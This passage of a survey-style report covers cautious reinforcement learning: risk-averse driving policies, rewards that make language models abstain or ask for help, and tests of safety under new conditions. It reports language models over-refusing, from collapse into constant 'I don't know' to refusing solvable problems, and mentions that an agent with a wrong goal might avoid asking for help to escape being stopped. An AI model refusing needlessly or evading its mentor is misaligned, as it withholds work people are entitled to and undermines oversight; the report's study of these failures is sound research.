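The CVaR constraint lowered PPO's return on four of the five tasks, while the steered diffusion model matched or beat the unsteered one on every task except Hopper. Many of these differences are uncertain because the standard errors on the walking tasks are several hundred points.

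Foffano and colleagues then changed properties such as body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. The steered agent matched or outperformed the other methods in most tests. The comparison with the unsteered model is the most informative because the steered agent was built on it, and steering made the policy noticeably more robust to large changes. The steered agent also outperformed agents trained on varied physics, which is some evidence against the view that varied training is always better. But plain PPO was also surprisingly stable, so part of the ranking may reflect how well each method was tuned.

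The steered agent's performance fell in some tasks under the most extreme changes, though it remained ahead. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the generator produces episodes that are hard but still plausible under the training physics, and rarely produces the outcomes of extreme physics, as the dual form predicts.

There is less evidence from driving. Ren, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Minimax Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, trained a risk-averse car at simulated intersections against a risk-seeking adversary, and report that it generalised much better to altered traffic environments. Because the training combined risk aversion with an adversary, the overall result doesn't show how much risk aversion contributed. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect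 of choosing CVaR better, but in much simpler tasks. In a coin-toss game and an inventory problem with altered transition probabilities, using CVaR instead of the mean as the method's outer risk measure lowered costs.

### Varying the aversion during a drive

A fixed α makes the agent equally averse to risk on familiar and unfamiliar roads. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) instead adjusts α at every step. It trains one network to imitate the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor on inputs unlike those in training, so its error can be used to measure unfamiliarity. In several simulated tasks with moving robots, this reduced failures by up to a factor of seven and improved generalisation by up to 14% compared with agents with fixed risk aversion or none. Like the ensembles, the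 method depends on the error rising when conditions become dangerous.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy choose its own risk level, but puts CVaR in a safety layer instead of the reward. The policy proposes a risk level, a safety margin and a movement for a robot in a crowd. The layer then changes the movement as little as possible while keeping the CVaR of a safety measure, based on the distance to each obstacle, at zero or above. For a normally distributed quantity with mean m and standard deviation s, CVaR at 10% is m − 1.75s. Kahn and colleagues' robots also multiplied a spread by a weight, but their spread measured disagreement between networks, while the one in *DiffCVaR* measures the expected variation in how obstacles move.

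Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulated crowds of different densities and in two conditions it wasn't trained on. They report that it had the best overall safety and generalisation of the methods they compared. The layer recalculates the constraint at every step, so the caution depends on the forecasts of how the obstacles will move as well as on what the policy has learned.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

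A designer who already has a policy that behaves safely can define caution as staying close to it. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, include this among several penalties on how a policy divides its time. Let p be the share of time the new policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted, and let q be the same for the trusted policy, estimated from demonstrations. The agent maximises

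return − c × KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

and c is the caution weight. If the demonstrations record where the driver went but not which actions the driver took, the penalty can compare the states alone.

In the choice between fast and slow driving, suppose the trusted driver goes fast 10% of the time. The agent has only one decision to make, and the best policy then has a simple form:

odds of driving fast = (0.1/0.9) × exp((7 − 6)/c)

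With c at 10, the agent drives fast 11% of the time, almost as rarely as the trusted driver. With c at 1 it drives fast 23% of the time, and with c at 0.1 nearly always. The penalty makes the agent slow because the trusted driver was slow, not in response to crashes themselves.

If the trusted driver never drove fast, q is zero for driving fast and the penalty is infinite, so the agent never drives fast, even where it would be safe. CVaR, by contrast, is not cautious enough about crashes that never occurred in training, because it gives them no weight.

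If all the demonstrations come from dry roads, the penalty for being on a snowy road is infinite at every speed. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid snowy roads, but no reason to slow down once it is on one.

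## Rewarding a model for abstaining or asking for help

Another way to make an agent cautious is to give it an action that is acceptable in almost any situation, such as stopping, declining to answer or calling for help, and to set the reward so that the agent takes this action whenever it would otherwise probably be wrong. Question answering is the simplest case because the agent makes only one decision and its answer is either right or wrong.

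### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns a. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c

This is more than a when

q > (a + c)/(1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns a points. With c at 4 and a at 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.8. If c and a are both zero, guessing is never worse than abstaining, so the model gains nothing by abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a c of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.99 when a is 0.

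Raising the reward for abstaining has the same effect as raising the penalty for a wrong answer. With c = 0 and a = 0.8, the threshold is again 0.8. The best policy depends only on where the reward for abstaining lies between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer.

Asking for help is a form of abstention whose value depends on the helper. If a mentor is right with probability m and each request costs k points, then a is (1 + c)m − c − k, and the agent should act alone only when

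q > m − k/(1 + c)

Suppose a mentor is right 99% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 point, and each request for help carries a penalty of 0.25 points. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the agent should ask when its own chance of being right is below 0.74. If wrong answers lose 4 points, that threshold rises to 0.94, because the penalty for asking matters less as the penalty for errors grows.

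These rules assume that the agent knows its own chance of being right, which is hardest to estimate on unfamiliar inputs.

### Drifting towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, neural networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a network that minimises squared error, that prediction is the average of the training targets. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. This pattern is more useful than the confident errors that neural networks have a reputation for making on strange inputs.

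Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from an input by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are the same for every input. Their explanation is that training tunes the weights to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so each layer's multiplication shrinks it further, until the biases determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result closely matched the best constant. They also proved, for a simplified type of deep network, that signals outside a narrow set of directions lead to small outputs.

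They observed the drift across eight image and text datasets. The shifts included photographs replaced by sketches, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new customers. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the outputs generally were to the constant.

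Outputs did not always move towards the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger internal signals than normal images, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but away from it when the researchers added speckled noise. It estimated higher ages for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A strange input can therefore cause a confident error if it resembles something the network relies on.

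Where the drift does occur, a designer can use it to produce caution. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, any given answer is right for a tenth of the images, so its constant is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The constant for abstaining is 0. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will therefore abstain once its predictions have drifted far enough, even without a detector for unusual inputs. With n equally common classes, abstaining has the highest constant whenever 1/n, the chance that a blind guess is right, is below the threshold (a + c)/(1 + c).

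On four image datasets, these reward predictors abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictors earned more than the classifiers as the images became less familiar. Their rewards were also fairly close to those of a classifier that the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar images. The comparison left out an obvious alternative, an ordinary classifier that abstains whenever its highest probability is below 0.8, without calibration on the unfamiliar images.

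### What the constant would be for a car

In principle, a designer could use the same effect to choose how a car behaves on unfamiliar roads. Suppose driving fast returns 10 on safe roads and −50 on dangerous ones, driving slowly returns 6 everywhere, and the car can tell the two kinds of familiar road apart. It learns to drive fast on safe roads and slowly on dangerous ones regardless of how many training roads are dangerous, but that proportion still changes the average returns. If 5% of the training roads are dangerous, fast driving returns 7 on average, so a network whose estimates revert fully to the averages on an unfamiliar road will drive fast there. If 10% are dangerous, fast driving returns only 4 on average, and the same network will drive slowly. The default switches from fast to slow when about one training road in 15 is dangerous.

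Reinforcement learning may undo this slow default. The constant for an action is its average reward across the times the agent took it. Once the car has learned to drive fast only on safe roads, nearly all its recent experience of fast driving is good, and the average rises towards 10. A designer who wants a slow default would have to keep the early crashes in the training data, or keep making the car drive fast on dangerous roads in simulation. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left tasks with many steps to later research.

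### A network that should have asked for help

In the digit task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the greedy agent almost never asked for help with clothing images. Wrong answers carry no penalty in this task, so the constants are 0.1 for each digit and 0.25 for asking. An agent that had drifted completely to these constants would have asked for help every time.

No experiment has established why it didn't, but the most likely explanation is that the predictions did not drift far enough. If the network starts out certain of one digit, its predicted reward for that digit has to fall from 1 to below 0.25 before the agent asks for help, which is 83% of the way to the constant of 0.1. In the experiment of Kang and colleagues, with a penalty of 4, the prediction has to fall from 1 to below 0, which is only 22% of the way to −3.5. A network that drifts halfway would therefore abstain in their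 experiment but name a digit here.

The images may also have mattered, because a coat or a boot fills more of the frame than a pen stroke and so may produce a strong internal signal, as the speckled noise did. The digit networks' small size or lack of weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, may have contributed too. However, Kang and colleagues saw the drift in an even shallower network on rotated digits, and some of their larger networks also had no weight decay.

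A simple test would be to retrain the digit networks with a penalty of 4 for wrong answers and change nothing else. If incomplete drift is the explanation, the greedy agent should ask for help with far more of the clothing. A designer would have to check both whether the constants favour the safe action and how strongly they do.

### How fine-tuning sets the default in language models

A language model first learns from a vast body of text and is then fine-tuned, or trained more briefly on particular tasks. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed that, because of this second stage, the model's default response depends on the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning rather than on all the examples. When a fine-tuning question is beyond what the model has already learned, the model has difficulty learning the right answer.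 It instead learns whatever response works best on average for such questions, and then gives that response to new questions on subjects it has learned little about.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and called a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. One version was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions. Another was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions at random. The first abstained more as test questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate throughout. The difference came from which questions had that answer in training, not how often it appeared.

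The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards that differed only in the score for abstaining. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 under the first reward and 0 under the second, so the thresholds for answering were 0 and 0.6. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining under the first reward but worse under the second. As expected from the formula, models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar, while models trained with the second increasingly abstained.

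This is clear evidence that a reward can determine how a policy behaves on unfamiliar questions. However, the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions and shared their style, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how a model would behave on a new kind of task.

Checking every fact in a long answer is slow during training, so designers usually train a reward model to do the scoring. The reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar topics. Kang and colleagues argued that overly high scores do more damage than overly low ones, because they reward the language model for inventing things. They built a conservative reward model by training it on answers written by the base model it was built from. Those answers were mostly wrong on topics the base model didn't know, so the reward model learned to give low scores there.

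For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which might contain true facts that the smaller model could not verify. The table shows the average share of true facts in the resulting texts.

| Task | Fine-tuning on example texts | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

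The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts per text, so most of the difference came from leaving out false ones. The ordinary fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog and his owner when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show. The model trained with the conservative scores briefly described the show as a series of short films with puppets.

### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

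Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, measured the effect of an abstention reward on larger sets of questions. Their ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. They compared it with a binary reward that gives −1 for anything except a right answer. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with the binary result first in each cell. Some models answered from memory, while others received retrieved documents.

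| Model | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, memory | 63% → 21% | 37% → 31% | 37% → 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, memory | 71% → 13% | 29% → 19% | 29% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 48% → 19% | 52% → 44% | 52% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, documents | 50% → 15% | 48% → 38% | 49% → 72% |

The ternary reward removed between three and eight wrong answers for every right answer lost. Some of those right answers were lost to justified abstentions. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right should abstain under this reward, even though it gives up a right answer four times in ten. Counting the needless abstentions would require estimating the model's chance of being right on each question.

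Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" to questions that the original model never got right in 256 attempts. Without documents, the Qwen version refused much more often than the one trained with the ternary reward. It gave slightly fewer wrong answers (11% of questions), but only about half as many right ones (10%).

The ternary reward worked less well on MuSiQue, the benchmark the models were least able to answer. Without documents, the share of questions Qwen answered correctly fell from 13% to 4%. About 40% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 34% for Llama. Both figures are below the 50% threshold, so the models were still overconfident when they answered, even though they refused most of the questions.

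*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate rewards could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) deals with questions that lack necessary information. Its reward also depends on whether the model correctly identifies what is missing, so a generic refusal is not enough. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and still performed well on answerable ones.

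In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can abstain at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward. This setup is closer to driving, where a car may have to pull over partway through a trip.

### How training can miss the threshold

The threshold describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. Many language models learn with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed ternary reward can make a model abstain far too often early in training. Most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores best.

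The model may then be unable to recover, because if every response in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the reward provides no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to proposals for penalising errors. Its remedy resembles an existing method that rewards the model for right answers and for stating its confidence accurately, with more weight on right answers. A separate rule can then select the answers that are confident enough to use.

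Driving has the same problem when a realistic crash penalty teaches an unskilled agent to stay parked. But a model can also keep answering under a penalty that initially favours abstaining, because its accuracy can rise during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on problems with numerical answers. The model was initially right 70% of the time when it answered, and at that accuracy a penalty of about 2.3 makes answering and abstaining equally good. With a penalty 1.25 times as large, the model needed 75% accuracy for answering to break even. It passed 75% within 40 training steps and kept answering 94% of the problems. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it needed 90% but reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering.

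The first of these models was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. The second probably refused many problems it could have solved reliably, since a set with an average accuracy of 80% is likely to include some easy problems. In both cases, the average accuracy seems to have influenced the model's behaviour more than the difficulty of each problem, although the formula applies to each problem separately.

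GRPO can also obscure the size of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a single model to follow an accuracy target p given in the prompt. The matching penalty is p/(1 − p), which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. Other researchers had tried this earlier, but their model ignored the target.

He and colleagues traced this to a step in which GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention counts as +1.73 and each wrong answer as −0.58 after the division, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty's size affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed penalty, so a designer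 who uses this method and doubles c may see less change than the formula predicts.

They solve this by removing the division. Large penalties then make training unstable, so they also multiply all the rewards for a given target by a factor that shrinks as training proceeds, which leaves the threshold unchanged. With a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Some of the shortfall from the 90% target may come from less familiar subjects, because the model had trained on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, while the benchmarks also covered science.

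Other researchers adjust the reward for abstaining instead. *TIAR* (2026) sets it according to how often the model's attempts at a question succeed, from 1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. If the success rate is p, abstaining earns 1 − 2p, while attempting an answer earns 2p − 1 on average. The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the threshold is the same as with the ternary reward, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining is twice as large. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, also makes the reward for abstaining depend on each question's difficulty. It then lowers the reward when the model refuses more than expected and raises it when the model refuses too little.

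### Handing over to a mentor

Plaut, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, sets out a research agenda in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* in which an agent should recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, preferably by asking for help. Some of this work, including the CoinRun experiments with a mentor, appears earlier in this report.

The agenda begins with objections to the alternatives. More varied training helps, but it can't cover a world that keeps changing. Designers can't rely on an agent to generalise correctly either, because its training may not contain the answer, as with the car that had met obstacles only in ditches. Constant human supervision would settle such cases, but it needs too many people, who may react too slowly. If agents ask for help only when they need it, one person can supervise many of them. An agent still has to do something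 safe while it waits, which for a car might mean slowing down.

Deciding when to ask has proved difficult. In 2026, Czempin and colleagues followed up the CoinRun experiments with a setup in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level after any request. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold, and under the other, it asked at each step with a fixed probability. An ensemble and more elaborate anomaly detectors did no better than choosing levels at random.

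The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that misses the coin spends longer in the level and has more chances to ask for help. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If the agent died on reaching the wall, the request would often come too late. Plaut describes the methods as having "moderate success at best". The drift towards a constant would probably not help either, because a level with a misplaced coin looks almost the same as a training level, so the network's internal signal is unlikely to shrink much.

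The results for language models are more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models fine-tuned for chat, this probability was a poor estimate of the chance of being right, and more capable models were no better calibrated. But it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this difference was more reliable in more capable models.

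A designer therefore can't apply the abstention formula directly to a chat model's probabilities. For example, a model might assign 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones. It would answer every question at a threshold of 0.5, even though a threshold of 0.85 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The designer has to find the right threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers, and that threshold may not work for new kinds of question.

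In another experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues let 12 language models abandon risky tasks. They ran the models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, and a language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models in the prompt when they must quit raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The stricter prompt produced a large gain in safety for a small loss in helpfulness, but the gain came from instructions, not from a reward, and on a single benchmark. Plaut also acknowledges that a general reminder to be careful, which the experiment did not test, might have worked equally well.

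The agenda's theoretical results concern irreversible mistakes. An agent cannot learn by trial and error which of two doors leads to permanent disaster, so it needs a mentor or some other source of information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor over time while asking less and less often. To do this, the agent must be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations and measure exactly how similar two situations are. Real detectors of unfamiliar inputs are far less precise, as the CoinRun results show.

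An agent with the wrong goal might also avoid asking for help, because the mentor would stop it. Plaut accepts this and says the approach is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch such an agent afterwards. An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it learn the objective. The CoinRun agents had no such uncertainty. They had already learned a single policy when the researchers added the rules for asking.

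## Testing whether cautious policies hold up in new conditions

A driving policy trained with a cautious reward may have learned when to be careful, or it may simply drive slowly, which a speed limiter could also achieve. A useful test has to show whether the policy stays cautious in new conditions, and whether the reward achieved more than a limiter would have.

### A test procedure

Suppose a designer has trained the dry-road car with a higher penalty for crashing and wants to know whether this helps on snow. The test could go as follows:

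1. Before training, choose the changed conditions, for example friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, and set them aside. Any tuning of the reward uses other conditions.
2. Choose measures that don't depend on the training reward, such as crashes, impact speeds and completed trips. Returns are unsuitable, because doubling the crash penalty lowers the return of a policy that crashes exactly as often as before.
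3. Train policies that differ only in the caution weight, with the same learning method, network, training roads and available actions. Train each version several times, since two networks with the same reward can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.
4. Test the ordinary policy again with a cap on its speed.
5. Test a policy that has trained on the changed conditions. Even a very good driver is slower on snow, and this policy shows roughly how much of any decline is unavoidable.

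The speed cap depends on how the cautious policy behaves. If the cautious policy averages 35 km/h on every surface, the designer caps the ordinary policy so that it also averages 35 km/h. If the capped car crashes no more often on snow than the cautious one, the cautious reward prevented no more crashes there than a speed limiter would.

If the cautious policy instead averages 45 km/h on dry roads and 25 km/h on snow, the designer needs to test the ordinary policy with two speed caps. A 45 km/h cap shows what slowing down for snow achieves. A 25 km/h cap makes the speeds on snow equal, so any remaining difference in crashes must come from something else, such as longer following distances. Even if no difference remains, the cautious policy has learned when to slow down. It covers a kilometre of dry road in 80 seconds, while the ordinary policy capped at 25 km/h takes 144.

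An ordinary policy trained without a cap may make errors in its manoeuvres when one is imposed, so a fairer comparison also includes a policy trained with the cap.

In the driving gridworld of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the policies differed only in how pessimistic they were, but they were compared with driving at full speed, not with a car whose speed was capped. The experiments below, on diabetes, highway traffic, model cars and drones, follow the procedure less closely, since none of them varied only a caution weight.

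### Crashes per hour and per kilometre

Suppose two policies each drive for 50 hours, and policy B has the more cautious reward.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,000 km | 400 km |
| Crashes | 10 | 6 |
| Crashes per 100 hours | 20 | 12 |
| Crashes per 1,000 km | 10 | 15 |

Policy B has 40% fewer crashes per hour than policy A, but 50% more per kilometre. The crash rate per hour is the rate per kilometre multiplied by the average speed, which is 20 km/h for A and 8 km/h for B. Any policy can therefore lower its hourly rate by covering less distance per hour, and the rate falls to zero if the car stays parked.

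Crashes per kilometre is the right measure for a delivery car, because the parcels have to travel the same distance under any policy. B would crash 1.5 times as often on the same deliveries and take 2.5 times as long. The hourly rate suits tasks that last for a fixed time, such as managing a patient's blood sugar with a device.

With so few crashes, neither comparison is reliable. If the two policies were equally dangerous per kilometre, B would have at least 6 of the 16 crashes about 29% of the time. If they were equally dangerous per hour, A would have at least 10 of them about 23% of the time.

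Counting crashes can also mislead. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *NeuronsGym*, built a simulator and a matching real arena for small wheeled robots. They point out that robots often slide along walls, which a collision count represents poorly, so they instead measure the share of the path that the robot travels without touching anything. On a 10 m path, a robot that slides along a wall for 2 m may have only one collision but scores 0.8, while a robot that bumps into things three times, for 5 cm each, scores 0.985. This measure doesn't distinguish a hard impact from a gentle scrape, so a designer would also need to record impact speeds.

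The NeuronsGym reward includes a collision penalty with an explicit caution weight. The penalty starts at less than 1% of its full size and grows until training iteration 20,000, much as Knox and colleagues suggested. Li and colleagues warn that a large weight makes the policy very conservative and interferes with exploration, but their baselines compare ways of moving a policy from the simulator to the robot, not different weights.

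They also chose a faster robot than usual, because errors in simulated dynamics are hard to study fully with robots limited to 0.5 m/s. This indirectly supports slow driving, since it suggests that such errors affect slow robots less.

### A small drop from a low score

The drop in a policy's score when conditions change can be a misleading measure of how well it holds up, because a policy that starts with a low score has less room to fall. Suppose an ordinary policy completes 90% of its trips on dry roads and 70% on snow, while a cautious one completes 50% and 45%. The cautious policy loses only 5 points, compared with 20 for the ordinary one, but it leaves more than half its trips on snow unfinished.

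Expressing the loss as a percentage of the original score doesn't solve this, because the cautious policy then loses 10% and the ordinary one 22%. The designer has to report both scores as well as the difference. This matters most for policies like the one in *V-Max* that drove accurately but made little progress.

### Safe for one patient, unsafe for others

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether policies that learned to treat one diabetes patient safely could treat others. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated patients every five minutes. Their inputs included the current glucose reading and the amount of insulin still active, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The patients were children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes treated with an insulin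 pump, or type 2 diabetes treated without a pump.

All eight learning methods were forms of safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate cost below a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d

Here Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit, which was 100 for every method. Some of the methods, such as PPO-Lag, in effect adjust the caution weight automatically, raising it while the cost is above the limit.

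The penalty was larger for low blood glucose than for high, because low blood glucose is more dangerous in the short term. Each milligram per decilitre below the safe range of 70 to 180 was penalised 7.5 times as heavily as each one above it, before extra penalties for extreme values and rapid changes.

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient for five million steps and repeated the training three times. They tested the policies for seven simulated days on patients not used in training. They measured the share of time that glucose stayed in the safe range, and a risk index that rises with dangerously low or high readings. Both measures are separate from the training reward.

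| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient → new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
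| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues' examples of safety requirements are more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the methods met both requirements with the training patient but neither with the new patients. Under these seven methods, the average time outside the safe range rose from 3.4 hours a day with the training patient to 5.9 with the new patients.

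A small drop in performance does not mean that a method works well with new patients. PCPO was the only method with no drop, but it was by far the worst. The problem was less pronounced among the other seven methods. FOCOPS had the largest drop but was third best with new patients, while TRPO-Lag had the smallest drop of the seven and came sixth.

These results are good evidence that a policy can meet a safety limit in training and fail to meet it elsewhere. They don't show whether cautious training helped, because every policy was trained with the same safety limit. A tighter limit might have left a margin for new patients. An experiment that varied only the limit would test this directly.

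Training on a single patient is also an extreme case, though Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on real patients are scarce. Some of the drop may have occurred because the other patients were harder to treat. Comparing the results with those of policies trained on the other patients would show how much of the drop this explains.

### Filtering actions at run time

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, which they call a shield, to the trained policies without retraining them. It checks the policy's options before each recommendation:

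1. If glucose is below 60, the filter strongly favours giving the patient carbohydrates and discourages any insulin.
2. If glucose is 80 or above, the filter takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, combines each with every possible meal size and predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours. It makes a combination much less likely if the prediction falls below 80 or rises above a threshold set somewhat under 180.
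3. Between 60 and 80, the filter makes no predictions, because small errors there made it overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending food.

A network makes the predictions by blending several basic glucose curves, using weights fitted to the patient's own readings. The filter can therefore adapt to a new patient while the policy stays fixed.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during the next two hours, then an action with predicted glucose of at least 80 throughout that period keeps actual glucose at or above 70 with at least the same probability. The margin is a little over twice the network's typical error in testing, which was 4.4.

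The guarantee depends on the network remaining accurate, and it could be inaccurate for an unusual patient. The filter also leaves unsafe actions possible. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from their log-probability, depending on the learning method, and even subtracting 5 makes an action about 150 times less likely relative to the safe ones.

The table shows the gain in time in range and the number of methods that met both requirements.

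| Diabetes type | Average gain in points | Smallest and largest gain | Methods meeting both requirements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 | −0.2 and 8.1 | 1 → 6 |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 | 2.0 and 14.2 | 1 → 5 |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 | 0.7 and 11.8 | 0 → 3 |

(The paper's text gives an average gain of 6.08 for type 1. Its own table comes close to that only without the two methods that didn't improve.)

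The filter raised the number of successful combinations from 2 to 14 out of 24. The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight for PPO-Lag and CPO apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, the same methods gained 8.1 and 4.7 points. For type 2 without a pump, the filter increased the time in range under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag but made glucose levels fluctuate more.

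A simpler filter based on fixed rules often made the policies worse. It forced a dose of insulin when glucose was very high, which could push glucose too low, and then forced a meal, which raised glucose again. Fixed rules could do better than the predictive filter with a very poor policy such as PCPO, because the predictive filter mostly works with the actions that the policy already favours.

These tests assumed that patients follow every recommendation except those the simulator blocks as unsafe. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the filter's predictions. The improvement also came from caution added after training, so it isn't evidence that a more cautious reward would have had the same effect.

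### Different rewards in denser traffic

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, varied the reward itself. They used large pretrained models to score driving against a description of a collision, because a collision is more concrete than "drive safely", which covers too many different situations for a model to recognise easily. At each step, a pretrained model converts the traffic scene and a sentence such as "a collision is happening" into two lists of numbers. The reward is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists, so it is higher when the scene looks less like a collision.

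The scene can be represented as an image, a short video or text that warns of possible collisions. The text version resembles an ordinary near-miss penalty based on time to collision. The pretrained model is needed only in training, and the policy itself receives the positions, speeds and directions of nearby cars.

Ye and colleagues compared these rewards with two simpler ones. One gave 0.2 points per step for surviving and up to 0.8 for speed, and the other rewarded only survival. They trained all the policies on a simulated four-lane highway and tested them on five lanes with denser traffic. A drive succeeded if the car survived 30 steps without a collision. The last column of the table shows the total distance divided by the number of crashes.

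| Reward | Successful drives, training traffic | Successful drives, densest traffic | Average distance, densest traffic | Distance per crash, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and speed | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 665 m | 1.6 km |
| Survival only | 17 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 424 m | 0.9 km |
| Avoid collision, image | 17 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 578 m | 1.6 km |
| Avoid collision, video | 17 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 600 m | 3.4 km |
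| Avoid collision, text | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 493 m | 1.2 km |
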